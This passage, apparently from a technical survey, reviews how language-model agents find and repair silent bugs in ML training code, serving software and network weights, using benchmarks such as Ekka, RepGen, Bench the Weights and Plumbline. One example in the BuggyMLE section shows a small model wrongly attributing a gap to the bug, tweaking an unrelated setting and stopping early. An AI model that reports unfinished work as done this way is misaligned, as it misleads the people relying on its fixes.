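Ekka starts by running the same prompts through both programs and recording the output of every component. The language model then works out which components correspond. Matching by name is unreliable. For example, both programs have a component called RotaryEmbedding, but it calculates a set of position values in Transformers and applies them in vLLM. The language model can therefore look up the code of any component, and an automatic check rejects matches with components that do not exist.

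Next, the language model writes a short program that puts the matched outputs into the same layout. In one example, Transformers produces three blocks of 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers per token, and vLLM produces a single block of 2,048, so the program has to join the three blocks before the comparison.

The last step separates faults from rounding. Ekka runs the trusted program twice, once in the low precision that the serving software uses and once in full precision, and calculates an error ratio for each component:

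error ratio = (distance of the suspect output from the full-precision output) ÷ (distance of the trusted low-precision output from the full-precision output)

The ratio is close to 1 if the suspect program has only ordinary rounding errors. Suppose the trusted low-precision output is off by 0.02. A suspect output that is off by 0.021 has a ratio of 1.05, and one that is off by 0.34 has a ratio of 17, the ratio Gu and colleagues measured for the faulty attention code in Gemma 3. Across several healthy models, 99% of ratios were below 1.41. In nine faulty components, the ratios ran from 3.13 to 1,094. Ekka's threshold of 1.5 falls between the two groups.

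One wrong output makes the later ones wrong too, so Ekka looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. A single spike that disappears more likely means that the layouts did not match. Ekka then lists three suspected components.

### Ekka and general coding agents on the same errors

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real errors, five times each. It found the faulty component in 80% of runs, and at least once for 88% of the errors. Two general coding agents, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and received the original bug report, the code, the model and a script that reproduced the symptom. Mini-SWE-Agent found the faulty component in about 52% of runs and OpenCode in about 46%.

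On a subset of nine errors, the researchers repeated the comparison with Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

| System | Sonnet 4.5, single run | Sonnet 4.5, any of five runs | Haiku 4.5, single run | Haiku 4.5, any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekka | 84% | 88% | 67% | 77% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 60% | 66% | 31% | 66% |
| OpenCode | 48% | 66% | 27% | 55% |

Ekka with the weaker model did slightly better on single runs than either general agent with the stronger one. With Haiku, Ekka found the Gemma fault in all five runs, Mini-SWE-Agent in one and OpenCode in none. The general agents tended to explore irrelevant code or focus on superficial differences. The test covered only nine errors, but the results suggest that a good procedure for collecting evidence can help as much as a better model.

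Part of the gap may come from a difference in information rather than method. Ekka always has a trusted run to compare with, and the general agents do not seem to have been given one. They could have set one up, since Transformers is public, but they had to come up with the idea themselves. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and a current model might well set up a trusted run unprompted.

Even the general agents, at around 50%, scored far higher than OpenAI's models did on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. But these errors were easier, because the agents could reproduce the symptom on demand, had three guesses, and only had to name a component. Most of the errors also had public fixes, which the model may have seen in training. Gu and colleagues also left out 24 otherwise suitable errors, mostly because they needed unavailable hardware or very large models.

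Within a month, Ekka diagnosed four errors that nobody had explained yet, and the developers confirmed all four diagnoses. In one case, SGLang was producing images with garbled lettering, and Ekka traced the problem to a normalization step. A diagnosis costs about $30 on average, which is cheap compared with months of a developer's time.

### What carries over to training

Training and serving share the forward pass, so the same comparison should also find a wrong attention window or incorrectly loaded weights in a training program, if a trusted version of the network exists. Ekka's error ratio builds on TTrace, which makes similar comparisons for training.

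Ekka records only the outputs of the network's components, but training also involves a data loader, a backward pass and an optimizer. It would have missed the gradient-accumulation error, which arose after the components had produced correct outputs. Long training runs are also harder to compare, because a rounding difference at the first step leads to slightly different weights, which then drift further apart. A debugger therefore has to restart both programs from the same saved weights and compare them a step or two at a time.

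In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own answers, which the training program often generates with the serving software vLLM or SGLang. A silent error in that software then corrupts the training data.

Research code often has no trusted version to compare against, because the method is new. A language model may be able to write a check for correct output instead. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* describes TransFuzz, a tool that starts from an old bug report and looks for other library functions with a similar purpose. A language model then writes a test for the same mistake in those functions, including a check of the expected result. The tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of which were more than three years old. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common automatic check, would have missed 96% of them.

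### How a softmax overflows

Gu and colleagues attribute about 19% of the root causes in their survey to numerical precision rather than faulty logic. In one of their 17 test errors, vLLM kept a running total in bfloat16, and the rounding errors built up. The format keeps so few digits that between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. A program that counts up by one and stores each result in bfloat16 never gets past 256, because 257 rounds to 256.

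Float16 rounds less coarsely, but its largest finite number is 65,504. The value of exp(x) reaches that limit at about x = 11.09, and results noticeably above it become infinity.

This matters because neural networks use exponentials constantly. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The table shows the calculation for scores of 12, 11 and 8, first directly and then after subtracting the largest score from each.

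| Score | Exponential in float16 | Direct result | Score minus 12 | Exponential | Repaired result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Infinity (true value about 162,755) | NaN | 0 | 1 | 0.721 |
| 11 | About 59,900 | 0 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.265 |
| 8 | About 2,980 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

In the direct calculation, the sum is infinite. Infinity divided by infinity is undefined, so the most likely token gets NaN, and the other two get 0.

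The subtraction does not change the true answer. Subtracting 12 from every score divides every exponential by exp(12), and this factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The largest exponential is now exp(0) = 1, so none can overflow. The exponentials of very low scores may still round to 0, but their probabilities were negligible anyway.

Rounding a small probability to zero can make the loss infinite, however. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the right token. If the right token's score is 18 below the largest, its shifted exponential, e^-18, is about 0.000000015, which float16 rounds to 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the loss is infinite. Simplifying the formula before calculating anything avoids this. The loss then equals the largest score, minus the right token's score, plus the logarithm of the sum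 of the shifted exponentials, which is roughly 18 in this case. The built-in functions of the major frameworks work this way, so the fault appears mainly when programmers write the formula themselves.

### Why a NaN appears late

A direct softmax can run in a training program for a long time before it fails. If the largest score starts at 2 and rises by 0.001 per step, it passes 11.09 after about 9,090 steps, where the exponential overflows and the loss becomes NaN, although the code has not changed. It is natural to suspect something that changed recently, such as the latest batch of data or the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate may even seem to help, because it slows the growth of the scores and delays the overflow.

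A NaN can also stay hidden after it first occurs. For example, the square root of 0 is harmless in the forward pass, but its slope there is infinite. In the backward pass, the program may multiply that infinity by 0, which gives NaN. The loss for that step still looks normal because the program calculated it before the backward pass. The optimizer then writes the NaN into the weights. If it reaches only the weights for one rare token, nothing visible happens until that token appears again, perhaps hundreds of steps later.

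The first NaN in the log is often a poor guide to the cause. Recording the largest value in each intermediate result is more useful because it can show that a calculation is close to overflowing before it does. For example, an exponential that evaluates to 40,000 in float16 is already near the format's maximum of 65,504.

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks*, collected 25,709 bug reports related to language models from three frameworks, including PyTorch, and eight toolkits. Of these, 1,530 (5.95%) concerned numerical stability or precision. In one, a PyTorch user's loss became NaN after a few epochs of training in a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit formats. The category also includes lost accuracy and saved models that would not load in a different format.

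The 5.95% is a share of reported bugs, and people mostly report what they notice. Failures to install or run properly on a user's system accounted for 18.21%. Gu and colleagues' survey covered only silent errors, and only in serving software, and numerical causes made up about three times the 5.95% share there.

### Language models rewriting unstable formulas

Subtracting the largest score is a well-known trick that appears many times in the training data of any current language model. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar, 2026) tested whether models can stabilize formulas that were not in their training data. The researchers made 2,037 new formulas, averaging 76 operations each, by nesting formulas inside one another. They took the original formulas from the test set of Herbie, a tool that automatically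 rewrites unstable expressions.

The models had to rewrite each formula to give more accurate results without changing its meaning. They worked either in separate attempts or in a loop of up to five attempts, in which they received the measured error of earlier rewrites as feedback. To score a rewrite, the researchers evaluated it in the usual 64-bit format and compared the results with a 256-bit calculation on at least 256 different inputs. They also checked whether the rewrite still computed the same function.

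Herbie improved 93.7% of the formulas. The four language models together improved 67.2%. The best single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, improved 45.5%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS improved 42.5%. GPT-4o mini and Phi-4, which are smaller or older, did worse.

The models did well when the fix was a textbook identity. One formula contained 1 − cos(u), which loses all accuracy when u is small. If u is 0.000000001, the cosine differs from 1 by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. A 64-bit number near 1 cannot represent a difference that small, so the computer gets 1 − 1 = 0. Opus 4.8 replaced the expression with 2 sin²(u/2), which is mathematically the same and gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. This reduced the average error of the whole formula from 4.5 bits to 2.6, out of a maximum of 53. Herbie's rewrite increased the error to 15.3 bits. Of the 129 formulas that Herbie could not improve, 79 were improved by at least one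 model.

The models did badly on formulas with branches, which use a different expression depending on the size of the input. About 15% of Opus 4.8's rewrites dropped the conditions. The models did even worse on 277 formulas with long constants, where their success rates ranged from 7.9% to 22%, against 88.1% for Herbie. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. GPT-OSS, for example, splits one such constant into 12 pieces, and a single wrong digit in the copy changes the formula's value. Even when Opus 4.8 kept all the variables and some of the branching, about a third of its rewrites computed a different function.

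In a second test, the models looked for inputs that produce large errors in 21 functions from mathematical libraries. The best of the four models and FPGen, a specialized search tool, each found the largest error for nine functions. FPGen found an error about 100 times larger than the models did for the dot product, which neural networks calculate constantly. But the models found a much larger error than FPGen did for matrix multiplication, which consists of dot products, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from these two results.

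Nguyen and colleagues' results apply only partly to training code. Many unstable formulas in training programs, such as the softmax, have standard remedies, and language models are best suited to these cases. The models also had no tools, whereas an agent could call Herbie or test its own rewrite at high precision. The researchers recommend combining the two approaches.

However, the experiment gives the model the unstable formula, so it doesn't test whether the model can find it. It also uses 64-bit numbers, which rarely overflow. In 16-bit training, the right fix often depends on the size of a constant, which the models handled worst. For example, programmers often add 0.00000001 to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In float16 that constant rounds to zero, so the code looks correct but can still divide by zero.

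### Reproducing bugs with RepGen

Ekka and its competitors started with a script that produced the symptom. Somebody has to write that script, usually from an incomplete bug report. *Imitation Game* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2025) introduces RepGen, which does this for deep-learning programs.

RepGen searches the project's code for the parts most relevant to the bug report, including the training loop and its dependencies. A language model tidies the report, plans the reproduction and writes a script. RepGen automatically checks the script for syntax errors, missing imports and similar mistakes. The language model also predicts the script's output and compares it with the reported symptom. If they do not match, RepGen tries again, up to five times before moving to another part of the code.

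Using a model with 7 billion weights, RepGen reproduced 85 of 106 real bugs (80%), taking about five minutes for each. The best result without RepGen was 60%, from DeepSeek-R1, which is almost 100 times larger but could not see the project's code. When given the code and plan that RepGen had prepared, and some of its automatic checks, DeepSeek-R1 reached 73%, so access to the right code explains much of the difference.

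The 80% also depends on how the researchers chose the bugs, because they kept only those they could reproduce themselves within an hour. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) describes a similar tool for bugs in the harnesses of AI agents. It reproduced at most 28% of them. The two tools worked on different kinds of bug, so the rates are not directly comparable, but RepGen's would probably be lower on unscreened reports. Of the 21 bugs RepGen failed to reproduce, ten involved incompatible library versions, six depended on particular data and five on particular hardware or software setups.

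Shah and colleagues also tested whether RepGen's scripts help developers reproduce bugs. They gave two bug reports each to 27 developers, 14 of whom also received the scripts. The developers with scripts succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts and took 11 minutes on average, while those without succeeded in 19 of 26 and took 26 minutes. The time saving is convincing, though partly to be expected when people are given a script to run. One participant described essentially running the code, checking the library version and seeing the expected error. The main measures covered only reproduction, so they do not show whether the developers also diagnosed or repaired the bugs faster.

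Silent bugs are harder to reproduce because the script also needs an oracle, a way to tell correct behavior from incorrect. *RepGen* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) gives an example from a library for building language models. A program was supposed to replace the placeholder −100 with 0 before passing data to the network, but it passed on the original data and raised no error. RepGen's script turned this into an ordinary failing test by intercepting the network's input, comparing it with the correct version and stopping with an error when they differed. It could do this because the bug report already explained what the input should have been.

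In the current version of the tool, a language model also decides whether the finished script has reproduced the bug. Shah and colleagues warn that the model can misread the script's output, particularly for silent bugs.

### AIFaultBench and its 5% rule

The same researchers released AIFaultBench in October 2026, with 770 real faults from 105 projects. After the audit that found most older collections unrealistic, they kept the original report, code version, setup scripts and logs for every fault. They spent up to three hours trying to reproduce each fault by hand and succeeded with 652 (85%). Of the other 118, 46 needed hardware, data, passwords or other things they lacked. The remaining 72 did not show the reported behaviour, or differences between software versions or randomness prevented reproduction.

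For a crash, Shah and colleagues required the exact error message reported. For a silent bug, they ran the program three times and required every result to be within 5% of the reported value, so for a reported accuracy of 60%, all three runs had to fall between 57% and 63%. This is stricter in one respect than RepGen's rule, which compared only the average of five runs with the reported value. But RepGen's runs used different random seeds, whereas AIFaultBench fixes the seed, so its three runs are less independent.

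The rule confirms that the program produces the reported number, but that doesn't quite confirm the fault. In this example, a corrected program with 62% accuracy would also pass the test. Many silent bugs have effects smaller than 5%. In the image-captioning program from the first section, the two first-step losses differed by less than 0.1%, so either would count as a reproduction of the other.

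AIFaultBench came out without scores for any language model, so it can be used to test models but doesn't yet show how well they debug. Shah and colleagues point out that anyone who uses it to test repairs will need additional checks. For silent bugs, it would help to also run the developers' corrected version and keep only the faults for which the buggy and corrected versions give clearly different results.

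## Finding faults in a network's weights without being told, November 2026

In nearly all debugging benchmarks, the model is told at the start that something is wrong, and in many it also gets a description of the problem. In two studies from November 2026, an agent received a trained network without being told that anything was wrong with it.

The faults are in the network's weights, or in the data going into or out of it, rather than in training code. The studies are still relevant to debugging code, because noticing a problem is the first step of diagnosis and because silent bugs in code can damage the weights. One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed was in a function that corrupted a model while saving it, and anyone who later loaded that file would have had only the weights to examine.

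Both studies build on weight-space programming, in which a language model reads a network's weights and rewrites some of them directly, without training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) described this ability at the start of the month. In one example, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small language model's weights, which stopped the small model from reasoning in loops and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

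But the researchers had asked Astra to improve the model's mathematics. The repair tasks in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) also specify the problem to fix, and in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026), agents edit image classifiers on request. In METR's task with corrupted embeddings, the agent gets less information but still knows that the model is broken.

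### Bench the Weights

*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) started with 42 public networks in seven domains, the largest with 230 million weights. An agent planted two or three bugs in each, changing at most 3% of the weights. The bugs had to be hard to spot, resistant to simple workarounds and exactly reversible, which guarantees that a complete repair exists.

A second agent then receives the altered network, with no indication that anyone has changed it. It has 25 minutes and can run the network only 50 times, on an ordinary processor. It can't use gradients, so it can't simply retrain the damaged part. Its score is the share of the lost performance it recovers on hidden test data, and a problem counts as solved if that share is at least 75%.

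Faro and colleagues tested 19 models, each in its own company's harness. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, recovering 80% of the loss on average and solving 30 to 31 of the 42 problems. Most of the models recovered between 10% and 38%. Astra also partly repaired some networks it did not solve. Even if it had completely restored every network it solved, it would still have had to recover roughly a quarter of the loss on the others to average 80%.

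Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% under the normal time limit and 83% with two hours, slightly more than Astra managed in 25 minutes. The ranking therefore partly measures speed. The two-hour result is more informative for most practical purposes, since someone with a broken model would wait two hours for a repair.

Agents do much worse at finding unannounced bugs in ordinary software. In SWE-sweep, a benchmark described by 杨 (2026) in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, an agent gets a whole code repository and no description of any bug. The 100 repositories contain 4,100 known bugs. GPT-6 Astra came first but fixed only 9.5% of them, or about four of the 41 in each repository on average. A network with two or three bugs and a measurable score is a much smaller search problem, so the 80% is probably weak evidence of how many silent bugs Astra would find in a large training program.

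### How recovered performance works

The second study, by Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, also scores repairs by the share of lost performance that they recover:

recovered performance = (score after the edit − score with the fault) ÷ (original score − score with the fault)

Suppose a network was 80% accurate before the fault and 50% accurate with it. An edit that raises accuracy to 74% scores (74 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 0.80, because it recovers 80% of the lost accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0, and an edit that lowers accuracy to 44% scores −0.20. The score can slightly exceed 1 if the edited network happens to be more accurate than the original on the test data.

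This puts large and small faults on one scale, but it makes the scores for small faults noisy. A chance difference of one percentage point changes the score by about 0.03 if the fault caused a 30-point drop, and by 0.50 if it caused a 2-point drop.

The measure also doesn't count how many faults an agent found. Some of Li and colleagues' models received images with inverted brightness and also had scrambled weights in one layer. On one type of network, undoing only the inversion recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the loss. The researchers count 0.8 or more as a repair, so these runs passed with the weights still scrambled.

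*BuggyMLE* (2026) also scores agents by recovery, but with bugs injected into machine-learning code. In one example, the only bug added random noise to the final test predictions, so it did not affect the validation score. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a validation score of 0.804 instead of the reference 0.809 and attributed the small gap to the bug. It adjusted an unrelated setting and stopped without opening the faulty file. An agent trained on tasks of this kind found the noise and removed it.

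### Why agents undo correct repairs

Faro and colleagues found from the run records that agents usually located the bugs but often undid correct edits that had not yet improved the score. This is a natural mistake when a network has several faults, because one badly damaged layer can ruin the result even if all the others are undamaged.

An invented example with ten classes, where guessing gives 10%, shows the problem:

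| Bug A | Bug B | Accuracy | Recovered performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 10% | 0 |
| Repaired | Present | 11% | 0.01 |
| Present | Repaired | 12% | 0.03 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 80% | 1.00 |

An agent repairs bug A, sees a gain of only one point, decides that the edit was wrong and undoes it. It then repairs bug B, sees a gain of two points and undoes that too. It returns the network with both bugs still in place, even though it had found and repaired each one.

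A correct repair can lower the score. If one bug doubles a layer's output and another halves the next layer's weights, the two partly cancel, so repairing only one leaves the other's full effect in place.

The agent could solve this by trying the edits in combination if it had few candidates. Three candidate edits give eight combinations, which fit within 50 runs of the network, but ten give 1,024. The agent therefore needs other evidence for keeping an edit, such as the repaired layer's weights now resembling those of similar layers. Ekka and TTrace get such evidence from a trusted version, which these agents did not have.

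The same habit could do more harm in real training code, where checking one change can take hours and few people would test every combination.

### Blind diagnosis in vision models

Li and colleagues studied less artificial faults. When someone moves an image model into a new system, a mismatch can make the model perform worse without causing an error.

| Where the fault lies | Examples |
|---|---|
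| Images going in | Red and blue swapped, brightness inverted, picture rotated by 90 degrees |
| Stored weights | Kernels mirrored, array axes in the wrong order, channels shuffled, two blocks exchanged, normalization statistics reset, some rows replaced by noise |
| Interpretation of the output | Class numbers shifted by one, box coordinates in the wrong order, the score for "background" raised |

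A kernel is a small grid of weights that a network slides across an image to detect a local pattern. Some software mirrors kernels before applying them, so a faulty conversion can leave them the wrong way round.

The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, could read the weights and run the network up to 50 times on batches of images. It had to submit a written diagnosis, an edit to the weights and a verdict on whether there was a fault. It could not change the image pipeline, so if the images arrived rotated, it had to rotate the kernels to match. This would remove the symptom but leave the root cause in the pipeline, though the agent could still identify that cause in its diagnosis.

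In the first round, the researchers told the agent that a fault existed, and it repaired 41 of 42 models. They compared the agent with three remedies that involve no diagnosis. The first, "try-all", runs a library of simple repair scripts, alone and in pairs, and keeps whatever works best. The second adjusts the network until its predictions become more confident. The third, fine-tuning, trains the network further on a few hundred labelled images. The table gives the median recovered performance for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

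| Fault | Agent | Try-all | Confidence adjustment | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue swapped (in the script library) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rows replaced by noise (in the script library) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Brightness inverted | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Picture rotated | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Kernels mirrored | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Axes in the wrong order | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
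| Channels shuffled | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.37 | −0.20 |

The agent added nothing on the two faults that the library covered, but it was far ahead on most of the others. The general remedies can also damage healthy models. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of healthy classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points.

In all later rounds, the researchers told the agent that there might be no fault, one or several. They also made some of these rounds harder by using smaller faults and pairs of faults.

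| Round | Faulty models repaired | Faulty models declared healthy | Healthy models edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 14 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Classification, one network retested with and without extra measurements | 12 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Segmentation (labelling every pixel) | 15 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, harder faults | 11 of 18 | 0 | None included |
| Detection (drawing boxes around objects) | 7 of 15 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
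| Segmentation, unpublished network | 8 of 9 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, five new fault types | 15 of 15 | 0 | None included |

Across these rounds, the agent repaired 82 of 120 faulty models and edited none of the 21 healthy ones. With so few healthy models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 16%. The instructions also gave the agent the score that the model had reportedly reached before the move, a useful hint that the developer of a new model would not have.

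The agent usually repaired the network once it had the right diagnosis. Across all rounds, it succeeded in 115 of 124 runs with a correct diagnosis, 8 of 25 with a partly correct one and none of 13 with a wrong one. An AI coding assistant judged the diagnoses, but a second language model, which did not see its labels, agreed on 154 of the 156 it checked.

When a network had two faults, the agent tended to repair the larger one and stop, attributing the remaining loss to noise or to a change in the data. This differs from the mistake that pairs of faults caused in *Bench the Weights*. When one layer had shuffled channels and another had mirrored kernels, the agent found both faults in two of three runs on ResNet-50, but it never found the mirrored kernels in 12 runs on two other networks.

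### What told the agent that something was wrong

The agent needed a reference for correct behavior, and some networks contain one. ResNet-50 and the segmentation network have normalization layers, which store the mean and variance that their inputs had during training. The agent could measure the same quantities on the new images and look for the first layer where they differed from the stored values.

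The 11 faults that the agent missed in the blind rounds were all in networks without a usable record of this kind. Eight were in ViT-B/16, an image classifier that stores no such statistics. To test whether this was the reason, Li and colleagues ran the agent twice on each of 12 faulty ViT models. Without extra information, it repaired four and declared four healthy. With statistics from a healthy copy, it repaired eight and declared none healthy. Because the faults were the same in both conditions, this is good evidence that the agent missed faults because it lacked the statistics.

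The other three misses were in the object detector, whose stored statistics don't match its behaviour even when it has no fault. In two of them, mirrored kernels had lowered the score by 5 and 9 points, but the agent judged the score to be within sampling error of the reported figure. It stopped after five runs of the network in one case and three in the other, with most of its budget unused.

Mathematics can sometimes reveal a fault without a stored reference. One fault in the detector raised the bias for "background", a constant that the network adds to that class's score before the softmax. In training, the gradient for each class's bias is the network's probability for that class, minus 1 if the class was correct. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class correct, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradients always add up to zero because the probabilities add up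 to 1. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the biases, which should stay close to its starting value of about zero.

In two of three runs, the agent worked this out, found a sum of 6.03 that came entirely from the background class, and subtracted it. The true error was 6. The agent needed neither labelled images nor an undamaged copy of the network.

The agent could also find faults without the stored statistics when the weights had a recognizable pattern. In one test, the researchers mirrored the kernels in six layers and then recalculated all the statistics to match the altered weights. The agent noticed that the pattern of large and small weights in those layers ran the opposite way from the pattern in the rest of the network. It repaired all three models, using almost all of its 50 runs each time.

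The agent might have simply remembered these well-known networks. According to Li and colleagues, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found that Opus 5.5 relied partly on its knowledge of familiar datasets when reading weights, and failed when the labels were in an unfamiliar order. They therefore trained the segmentation network further and shuffled its internal channels in a way that did not affect its output. The agent still repaired eight of nine faulty versions, compared with nine of nine for the public network. It can't have relied on remembering individual weights, but general knowledge of how such networks look may still have helped.

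### Whether the job needs an agent

After the main rounds, Li and colleagues wrote the best repair script they could, using what they now knew about the fault types and the agent's solutions. The script uses the normalization statistics to find suspicious layers, then tries a list of repairs, such as mirroring the kernels or swapping two blocks. It keeps a repair only if the score rises by at least one point on each of two sets of labelled images, and repeats the process up to three times.

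| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation models repaired | 23 of 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Detection models repaired | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Healthy models edited, both tasks | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Models with five new fault types repaired | 4 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The script and the agent did not repair exactly the same detectors. The script repaired one with six mirrored layers, where the agent had failed to find the fault in 36 runs of the network. The agent repaired one with shuffled channels, which the script could not repair.

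An agent is therefore unnecessary for faults that somebody has already described. A script does about as well, takes seconds to minutes instead of up to an hour, and gives the same answer every time. But the script contains what the agent had discovered, so their similar performance does not show that the researchers could have written the script without the agent.

The five new fault types test the agent's advantage more directly. They included a layer with the signs of its weights reversed and a classifier with pairs of classes exchanged. The agent diagnosed all 15 models correctly, typically after running the network four times. The comparison favours the agent because the researchers chose faults they knew the script did not cover. Five more entries in the script's list would have fixed these faults, although someone would have had to think of those entries first.

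This advantage matters for unfamiliar code, since a newcomer seldom knows what kind of fault to expect. But the evidence comes from one language model and from clean, reversible faults, and real damage is often messier. If a copy of the original model exists, Li and colleagues recommend first comparing the suspect model with it, which locates most conversion errors without an agent or a special script. When an agent does find a new kind of fault, its solution can be added to the script as another check.

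## What the benchmarks leave out of real diagnosis

Diagnosing a real failure can involve six steps: noticing, reproducing, localizing, explaining, repairing and verifying. Most benchmarks start with a fault that somebody has already noticed. The table compares the main benchmarks.

| Test | Steps it requires | What the solver knows at the start | Who wrote the code | Fault | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
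| DSDBench | Localizing, part of explaining | The program is faulty | Language models, partly from working programs | Injected, or a model's own mistake | Recorded cause and effect lines |
| MLDebugging | Localizing, repairing | The program is faulty, and what it should do | Partly GPT-4o | Injected, or a model's own mistake | Test cases |
| MLE-bench, PaperBench | Potentially all six, none graded separately | The job to do | The solver | The solver's own mistakes | Hidden test data, or a list of requirements |
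| ML-Dev-Bench debugging tasks | Localizing, repairing | A description of the problem | Supplied with the task | Apparently injected | Automated checks |
| METR's corrupted embeddings | Repairing | The model is damaged | Supplied with the task | Injected | A score |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Localizing, explaining | The symptom | OpenAI's staff | Real | The root cause that the team found |
| OpenAI's 41 research bugs | Mainly localizing and explaining, with noticing in six tasks | No hint in those six tasks | OpenAI's staff | Real | What the researchers found |
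| Serving errors collected by Gu and colleagues | Localizing | A bug report and a script that shows the symptom | Developers of vLLM and SGLang | Real | The component known to be faulty |
| RepGen | Reproducing | A bug report | Developers of public projects | Real | The reported symptom |
| *Bench the Weights* | Noticing, localizing, repairing | Nothing about a fault | Public networks | Injected | Hidden test score |
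| Vision models tested by Li, Cai and colleagues | Noticing, localizing, explaining, repairing | After the first round, that there may or may not be a fault | Mostly public networks | Injected | Score of the fault-free model |

In the two tests where the solver isn't told whether a fault exists, the faults are injected into a network's weights or its inputs and outputs. In nearly all the tests with real faults, the solver starts with a known symptom. Only OpenAI's six auditing tasks combine real faults with no hint. None of the tests seems to grade whether the solver checked its own repair as thoroughly as ebsmothers did for torchtune, by also confirming that training without gradient accumulation still worked.

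### Noticing a fault that nobody has reported

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for finding faults in training code before its teams rely on the code. A coding agent runs fixed checks on each part of a training run. Most checks compare that part with a trusted reference, such as the original model's files or a slower, more precise calculation. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems in three training frameworks and five models.

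Of these problems, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those occurred in runs that had passed the checks for stable training. In one case, a program loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some weight matrices swapped. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still correct. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, and the loss then fell as usual. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have noticed the error immediately, but a newcomer might not have known it.

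Another fault did not show up in the loss. An optimizer stored the weights in bfloat16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. Because of rounding, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value. Near 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, but a step at this learning rate typically changes a weight by about 0.000005, so the result rounds back to the old value.

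Someone looking for unreported faults also has to inspect a lot of sound code, so even a good reviewer raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faulty files but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer then flags 8 faulty files and about 50 sound ones (5% of 990), so only 14% of the alarms are right. Catching all ten faulty files would raise this share only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45%.

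A bug report improves these odds. If the symptom narrows the search to ten files, one of which is faulty, then on average about 64% of the files the same reviewer flags will be faulty. A test in which the model is told that a short program contains a fault therefore measures debugging in the situation where false alarms matter least.

### How often AI reviewers flag sound code

The clearest measurements come from tests that include sound programs. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) used backtests, programs that try out a trading strategy on past prices. Some typical faults in backtests are forms of data leakage, such as using future prices. The researchers made 48 faulty programs and paired each with a sound version that differed in one detail.

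DeepSeek V4 Flash's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Without a list of possible flaws, it caught 35 of the 48 faulty programs but flagged 45 of the 48 sound ones. With a list of eight flaws, it caught all 48 faulty programs and flagged 10 sound ones. When the prompt also said that sound programs were common, it still caught every faulty program and flagged no sound ones. Asking it to act as a "skeptical reviewer" raised the number of sound programs flagged from zero to five.

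The false alarms often pointed to code meant to prevent the reported fault. For example, the model reported leakage and cited the lines that kept the training and test periods apart. Its stated confidence was little help in spotting false alarms, which made up 35% of the judgments on sound programs even among the audits with the highest confidence.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on short scientific programs, each one step of a larger research problem. The model flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones when it read each program once. These figures rose to 72.8% and 36.0% when it read each program eight times and a single objection was enough to flag it. When an earlier prompt opened with the whole research problem instead of the single step, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs. Some of its objections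 were that the step did not solve the whole problem.

Dong got better results with faulty datasets by combining the model with an ordinary program that checked the data against its documentation. Together they flagged 112 of 140 faulty datasets (80%). The program raised no false alarms, and the model flagged 2.9% of the clean datasets.

The next table applies these rates to 1,000 items of which 10 are faulty.

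| Reviewer | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Dong, datasets, model and checking program | 8 | 29 | 22% |
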